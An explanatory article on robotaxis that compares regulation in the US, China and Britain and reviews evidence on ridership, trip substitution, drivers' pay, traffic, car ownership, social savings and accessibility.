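Congress has moved more slowly. In 2017 the House of Representatives voted to raise the exemption limit in stages to 100,000 vehicles a year, but the Senate never passed the bill. House members proposed a limit of 90,000 in early 2026, but it had not become law by the summer. In July, Kevin Mullin, a Bay Area Democrat, introduced a narrower bill. It would set national standards to keep driverless cars from obstructing emergency crews, as ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reported, but it would not open New York or Washington to robotaxis.

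### City permits in China and national law in Britain

Chinese operators need permission from each city. Shenzhen gave Pony.ai its first citywide permit for fully driverless commercial service in 2025, according to *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026). National guidelines set some common conditions, including the minimum of one remote safety operator for every three cars, but a Shenzhen permit doesn't allow Pony.ai to carry passengers in Shanghai. A willing city can move quickly without waiting for a national law, but an operator that wants to run in ten cities needs ten approvals. In Texas, a single state authorisation covers all the cities where Tesla runs driverless cars.

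Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a national system for self-driving vehicles. The government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human. The company behind the driving system then takes responsibility for how the car drives. The government planned to permit pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and expects to have the whole national system in place in the second half of 2027.

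Britain also has the local veto that California rejected. A service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of the authority that licenses taxis in the area. Transport for London is the only such authority in London, so one decision could open the 100 square miles that Waymo plans to cover. Greater Manchester, where Pony.ai hopes to operate, has traditionally had ten licensing authorities, one for each borough.

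## What robotaxis change in how people travel

Few people use robotaxis, even in places where they are legal and common. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, 5% said they had ridden in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). In the University of Southern California's LABarometer survey (2026), 1,280 Los Angeles County residents reported between February and May how they had got around in the past year. Of these, 5% had taken a robotaxi and 28% had used Uber or Lyft. Private vehicles were used by 91%, according to LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA*.

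San Francisco is the best place to look for wider effects because Waymo already had 22% of the ride-hailing trips that started and ended inside the city in late 2025, according to *Regulating Robotaxis*. Records of actual trips are the strongest evidence of how those rides change travel. Surveys of what people say they would do are weaker evidence, and mathematical models can show only what might happen.

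### People who try a robotaxi take more rides

The most convincing measurement comes from a ride-hailing company that introduced robotaxis in one district of a large Chinese city in May 2022. *Beyond Automation* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studied 15,220 customers who had asked for either kind of car. The app assigned cars by availability, so it was largely luck that 5,813 of them got a robotaxi and 9,407 always got a human driver.

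Over the four months after the launch, people who had ridden in a robotaxi took 23.2% more rides a week with the company than those who had not. That is only about one extra ride every six weeks, because these customers averaged less than one ride a week. Robotaxis cost about the same as ordinary rides, so lower fares can't explain the increase. Rides for which people had not requested a robotaxi also rose, by 10.2%.

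Some of the extra rides probably came from rival companies. Customers who also booked through another app shifted towards this company inside the robotaxi district and away from it elsewhere. But people who seemed to use only this company's app also took more rides in the district, which suggests that some trips were new to ride-hailing. A possible weakness is that the robotaxi group includes more people whose travel was growing anyway, because people who requested more rides after the launch had more chances to get a robotaxi. However, their rides outside the district fell, which is some evidence against this.

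American receipts show a similar pattern. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compares the first half of 2025 with the first half of 2026 for established Uber riders in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix.

| Average per rider in six months | 2025 | 2026 | Change in all rides | Change in Uber rides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 268 people who started using Waymo in between | 22.8 rides | 25.3 rides | +11.0% | −13.8% |
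| 9,493 people who never used it | 12.9 rides | 11.4 rides | −11.6% | −13.2% |

Uber trips fell by almost the same percentage in both groups, so there is no sign that Waymo caused the drop. The director of the LABarometer survey told LAist that Uber and Lyft use had also dropped slightly in Los Angeles and wondered whether Waymo was responsible, but that drop may not be due to Waymo either. The Waymo users' extra rides are weaker evidence than the Chinese result, because nobody assigned these people to Waymo. Someone who starts going out more may try a new service and take more rides of every kind.

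In Wuhan, where Baidu runs a large service, low fares make demand harder to interpret. Cai and Wang (2025) report in *From Trial to Deployment* that robotaxi fares there were about a third of taxi fares. They analysed 336 survey responses from 2024 and 2025, and four in ten respondents had never taken a robotaxi. Half of the respondents ranked the robotaxi first in at least five of ten imagined trips. Only 36% said they would keep using robotaxis often if fares matched or slightly exceeded those of taxis, and 34% said they would not.

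The paper also concludes that sensitivity to cost is the strongest predictor of choosing a robotaxi, but the estimate is too uncertain to support this. Its *t*-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) is 0.44, and researchers usually look for at least about 2. Respondents' direct answers about fares are more useful, although more than 80% of respondents were in their twenties or thirties.

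### Which trips robotaxis replace

How the extra rides affect traffic and public transport depends on what people would have done otherwise. A Californian study of Uber and Lyft, a useful proxy for robotaxis, tracked about 9,600 people in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and San Diego with a phone app, according to 48 Hills, a San Francisco news site. More than half of the ride-hailing trips replaced public transport, walking, cycling or carpooling, or would not otherwise have happened. Streetsblog SF's *Report Half of Uber Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options* (2024) reported that public transport was the most common alternative, at around 30%. New trips made up 5.8%.

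Robotaxis may differ, because many of their riders would otherwise have taken an Uber. The table shows how much the change in miles driven depends on how riders would otherwise have travelled. It uses Waymo's California average of 8.2 miles driven for each 4.25-mile ride, and assumes that Uber and Lyft cars drive 40% of their miles empty.

| What the rider would have done | Miles driven without the robotaxi | Miles added by the robotaxi |
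| --- | --- | --- |
| Taken Uber or Lyft | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| Driven their own car | 4.25 | 3.9 |
| Taken a bus, walked or stayed at home | 0 | 8.2 |

If half of Waymo's riders would have used Uber or Lyft, and the rest are split equally between the table's other two rows, each ride adds about 3.6 miles of driving. That split is invented, and the table ignores the miles people drive while looking for parking. More sharing would reduce the figure, but *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* found that Waymo carried about 1.4 passengers per ride throughout its first 29 months of commercial service in California.

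### Drivers' pay

Two reports from Gridwise, a company that tracks drivers' earnings, seem to contradict each other about Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Drivers in these cities completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier (Quartz, 2026). Hourly pay before expenses was falling in three of the five cities, while it rose nationwide (Gridwise Analytics, 2026).

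The newer report, Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, compares the second quarter of 2024 with that of 2026. In San Francisco, drivers' quarterly earnings rose by 16%. The typical fare stayed at $16.95, but Uber or Lyft kept $1.64 per trip, down from $3.10. The platforms' share of the fare fell in all five cities but rose by 6.9% in the rest of the country.

Both reports could be right. If a driver gets fewer trips but keeps more of each fare, hourly pay may rise or fall, and quarterly earnings also depend on hours worked. If some drivers quit, average earnings among those who stay may rise even as drivers' total earnings fall. Prices also went up over those two years, so the 16% rise is smaller after inflation. Gridwise says its figures cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes. Still, the lower fees in San Francisco fit the idea that competition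 from Waymo has so far cost the platforms more than their drivers.

Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026) reported that a drivers' union in the city says its members have lost income, but the union has anecdotes and screenshots rather than combined data. A union representative acknowledged that higher petrol, insurance and maintenance costs could also be responsible.

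In some models, robotaxis can make travel worse. Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin find in a working paper that a badly managed change to driverless cars can reduce drivers' income and give customers poorer service, according to UCLA Anderson Review. This could happen if robotaxis took the busy downtown trips and drivers then quit, leaving people in the suburbs with longer waits. In another model, described by Maryland Smith Research (2026), a robotaxi company sets low fares and Uber and Lyft match them. More people then choose a car over other ways of travelling, and congestion and waiting times can rise for everyone. San Francisco has not yet followed this pattern, since Waymo charged more than its rivals and the typical Uber or Lyft fare did not fall.

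### Public transport and traffic

Robotaxis are too few to have taken a large share of passengers from San Francisco's buses and trains. Waymo carries about 300,000 passengers a week in the Bay Area. If 30% of them would otherwise have taken public transport, the city's Muni network and the regional BART trains lose about 90,000 trips a week, or about 2% of their combined total of roughly 4 million. Public transport ridership in spring 2025 was well below its 2019 level but growing, according to the county transportation authority's *Congestion Management Program 2025* (SFCTA, 2025).

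The same report found that midweek traffic counts rose by 5% between 2023 and 2025. Robotaxis can explain only a small part of that. Even if Waymo's current 1,200 Bay Area cars drove only in the city, they would account for about 2% of the roughly 9 million miles driven there each day, and the fleet was much smaller in 2025. People returning to offices are a more likely cause.

A larger robotaxi fleet could worsen San Francisco's traffic. Uber and Lyft accounted for two-thirds of the growth in the city's traffic between 2010 and 2016, according to studies cited by Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. David Zipper told Streetsblog SF that empty robotaxis also "thicken traffic".

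Evidence from other cities is much less consistent. *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (Hall, 2026) reviews research on Uber, Lyft and similar services. In one analysis that pools earlier studies, the estimated effects range from a 38.9% fall in public transport ridership to a 146% rise, and from 4.5% shorter travel times to 29% longer ones. The average effects are close to zero. Ride-hailing that takes riders from buses in one city may help people reach the station in another.

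### When a household could give up a car

Asking riders how they would otherwise have travelled can also give the wrong answer about the long-run effect of ride-hailing. Hall gives the example of a woman who sells her car because she can use ride-hailing in emergencies. When she does use it, she would otherwise have taken the bus, so a survey counts the trip as one lost to public transport. But without ride-hailing, she would have kept her car and driven nearly everywhere.

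Studies disagree on whether ride-hailing reduces car ownership. Of the seven that Hall cites, two found an increase, two no effect and three a decrease. Ride-hailing can raise ownership because some people buy cars to work as drivers, which robotaxis would not cause. Households may take three to five years to adjust how many cars they own, and San Francisco's robotaxi service had been open to everyone for only about two and a half years by December 2026. Phoenix has had open service for six years, but with a much sparser fleet.

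Fares will probably decide the matter. Suppose a car costs $6,000 a year in depreciation, insurance and parking, plus $2 per trip. At $20 a ride, robotaxis are cheaper only for someone who makes fewer than 333 trips a year, or about six a week. At $10 the limit is 14 a week, close to the 16 trips of all kinds that an average American makes. (The costs are made up, and a household that keeps a second car needs fewer rides.)

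A household that gives up its car for robotaxis doesn't necessarily reduce traffic. Each mile a passenger travels in a Californian robotaxi takes about 1.9 miles of driving, so the household must cut its car travel almost in half before it causes less driving than it did before. It may well do so, because a trip now costs $20 instead of $2, which makes walking to a nearby shop more attractive. Giving up the car also frees a parking space, which is a benefit whether or not traffic falls.

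### Fogel's social savings

Economic historians can measure how much a new form of transport matters by estimating its "social saving". In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Robert Fogel asked what it would have cost to move the freight that railroads carried in 1890 by the next best means, mostly boats and wagons. The social saving is that cost minus the cost by rail, or (*c*ₐ − *c*ᵣ) × *Q*, where *c*ₐ and *c*ᵣ are the costs per ton by the alternative and by rail, and *Q* is the number of tons.

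Fogel's answer was about 2.7% of the national product for agricultural freight and under 5% for all freight, surprisingly little for a technology many historians had considered indispensable. The main criticism is that he held the rest of the economy fixed. Without railways, farms and factories would have been in different places, and many factories would have been too small to produce cheaply. Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later included effects on manufacturing and estimated much larger gains.

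The obvious alternative to a robotaxi is an Uber. *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (Axios, 2026) reports that the average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $2.22 more than the average Uber, so the saving was negative. Tesla's average was $8.17, less than half of Uber's, but its cars there have a person on board, so Tesla was probably charging less than the ride cost. That moves money from shareholders to riders and saves society nothing. Fogel's method compares costs rather than fares, and a robotaxi could use fewer resources than an Uber even if its fare were higher.

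The table applies three savings per ride to Waymo's roughly 580,000 rides a week and to the 350,000 robotaxis that BCG forecasts for America in 2035, assuming each car provides 166 rides a week.

| Saving per ride | Waymo in September 2026 (30 million rides a year) | Forecast fleet (3 billion rides a year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −$2.22 (price difference from Uber) | −$67 million | −$6.7 billion |
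| $5 (invented) | $150 million | $15 billion |
| $10 (invented) | $300 million | $30 billion |

Even the largest figure is only about 0.1% of America's national product of roughly $31 trillion. To match Fogel's 2.7% with a saving of $10 a ride, robotaxis would have to provide around 40% of all trips in the country. Most of those riders would otherwise drive a car they already own, so saving them $10 a trip would be very hard. The forecast fleet would provide a hundred times as many rides as Waymo does now, so the number of rides affects the total saving far more than whether each ride saves $5 or $10. But the number of rides also depends on the price, since few people will leave their cars at home for a $20 ride.

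By Waymo's estimate, its robotaxis prevent about 46 serious crashes a year. Assuming each crash prevented is worth $2 million, the safety benefit is $92 million a year, or roughly $3 a ride. Adding this to the table makes its first row positive.

Fogel's method can also overstate the gain, because it counts every ride as if people would have paid the old price for it. Suppose fares fall from $20 to $10 and rides grow 2.8-fold, which implies a price elasticity of −1.5. The method gives a gain of $28 per original ride, but the area under the demand curve between the two prices gives only about $17.

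### Blind riders, wheelchair users and rural residents

An average saving also hides large differences between riders. Someone who can't drive may have no alternative except asking a relative or staying at home. Waymo's October announcement for Tampa quotes Scott Young, who chairs the board of a local organisation for blind people, as saying that transport is its clients' biggest barrier to independence. Waymo chose that quote, but the benefit is easy to believe, and it doesn't depend on robotaxis being cheaper than Uber.

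Some riders also value being alone in the car. In the LABarometer survey, 21% of women considered driverless services safe from harassment or crime, while 13% said the same of Uber and Lyft. Men rated the two almost equally. Only 9% of all respondents considered driverless cars safe from crashes, so many people who could benefit may not yet want to try one.

Wheelchair users gain less. Those who stay in their wheelchair during the ride need a ramp and a way to secure the chair, and an ordinary Jaguar has neither. Others can transfer to a car seat but need someone to fold the chair and put it in the boot, which a human driver can do. *Regulating Robotaxis* warns that wheelchair users could end up worse off if robotaxis displaced public transport, which has to meet stricter accessibility rules.

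Cost is a problem for rural residents. A robotaxi that takes someone 20 miles to a hospital and returns empty drives 40 miles, which costs $40 at the $1.00 a mile of the Californian example. A subsidy might still make sense where a nearly empty bus costs even more per passenger.

Robotaxi use is also uneven within a service area. *Examining the determinants of robotaxi demand in San Francisco* combined trip records from September 2023 to August 2024 with census and map data. Demand was lower in disadvantaged neighbourhoods and higher in walkable ones with many jobs, where people usually have good alternatives. Waymo had a waiting list in the city for most of that period, so the pattern may partly reflect who signed up early.

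### Why the rules may matter more than the technology

*Regulating Robotaxis* argues that the effect of robotaxis on society will depend on how governments regulate them. Companies don't pay for the delays their empty cars cause other people, so they have little reason to prevent them. The article therefore considers a tax on every mile driven and a charge for using congested streets. Car owners have long resisted both, but a few companies with fleets are easier to regulate than millions of drivers, provided that governments act before robotaxis become popular enough for riders to resist too.

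A city that limits the share of time cars spend empty could add to congestion, according to a model that Hall describes. To keep its cars full, a company would cut fares in the centre, where demand is greatest, and attract more trips to the most congested streets. A charge per trip worked better in the model. But where such charges exist, riders pay most of them, and people in neighbourhoods with poor public transport find it hardest to switch to another way of travelling.

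*Regulating Robotaxis* also gives a less familiar warning, about monopoly. A larger fleet gives shorter waits, which attract more riders, who pay for more cars. The formula for the distance to the nearest idle car implies that if two companies split a fleet equally, each one's nearest car is on average 41% further away (a factor of √2) than if one company ran all the cars. An app that searched both fleets would remove that disadvantage. The article proposes requiring companies to allow such access, letting any qualified company enter the market, and banning contracts that lock riders in.

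In case one company dominates anyway, the article proposes transparent fares that do not depend on who the rider is, and a fleet large enough for emergencies. Such a fleet would be expensive, because the cars needed only for an evacuation would stand idle on most days.

Uber and Lyft already dominate American ride-hailing, but they can't raise fares far because people can drive or take a bus instead. A robotaxi monopoly would become dangerous if people had fewer of those alternatives, for example because a city had cut its bus routes and households had sold their cars. Waymo is far from that position. Even in San Francisco, its rivals carried more than three-quarters of ride-hailing trips in late 2025, and most Americans still have a car at home.
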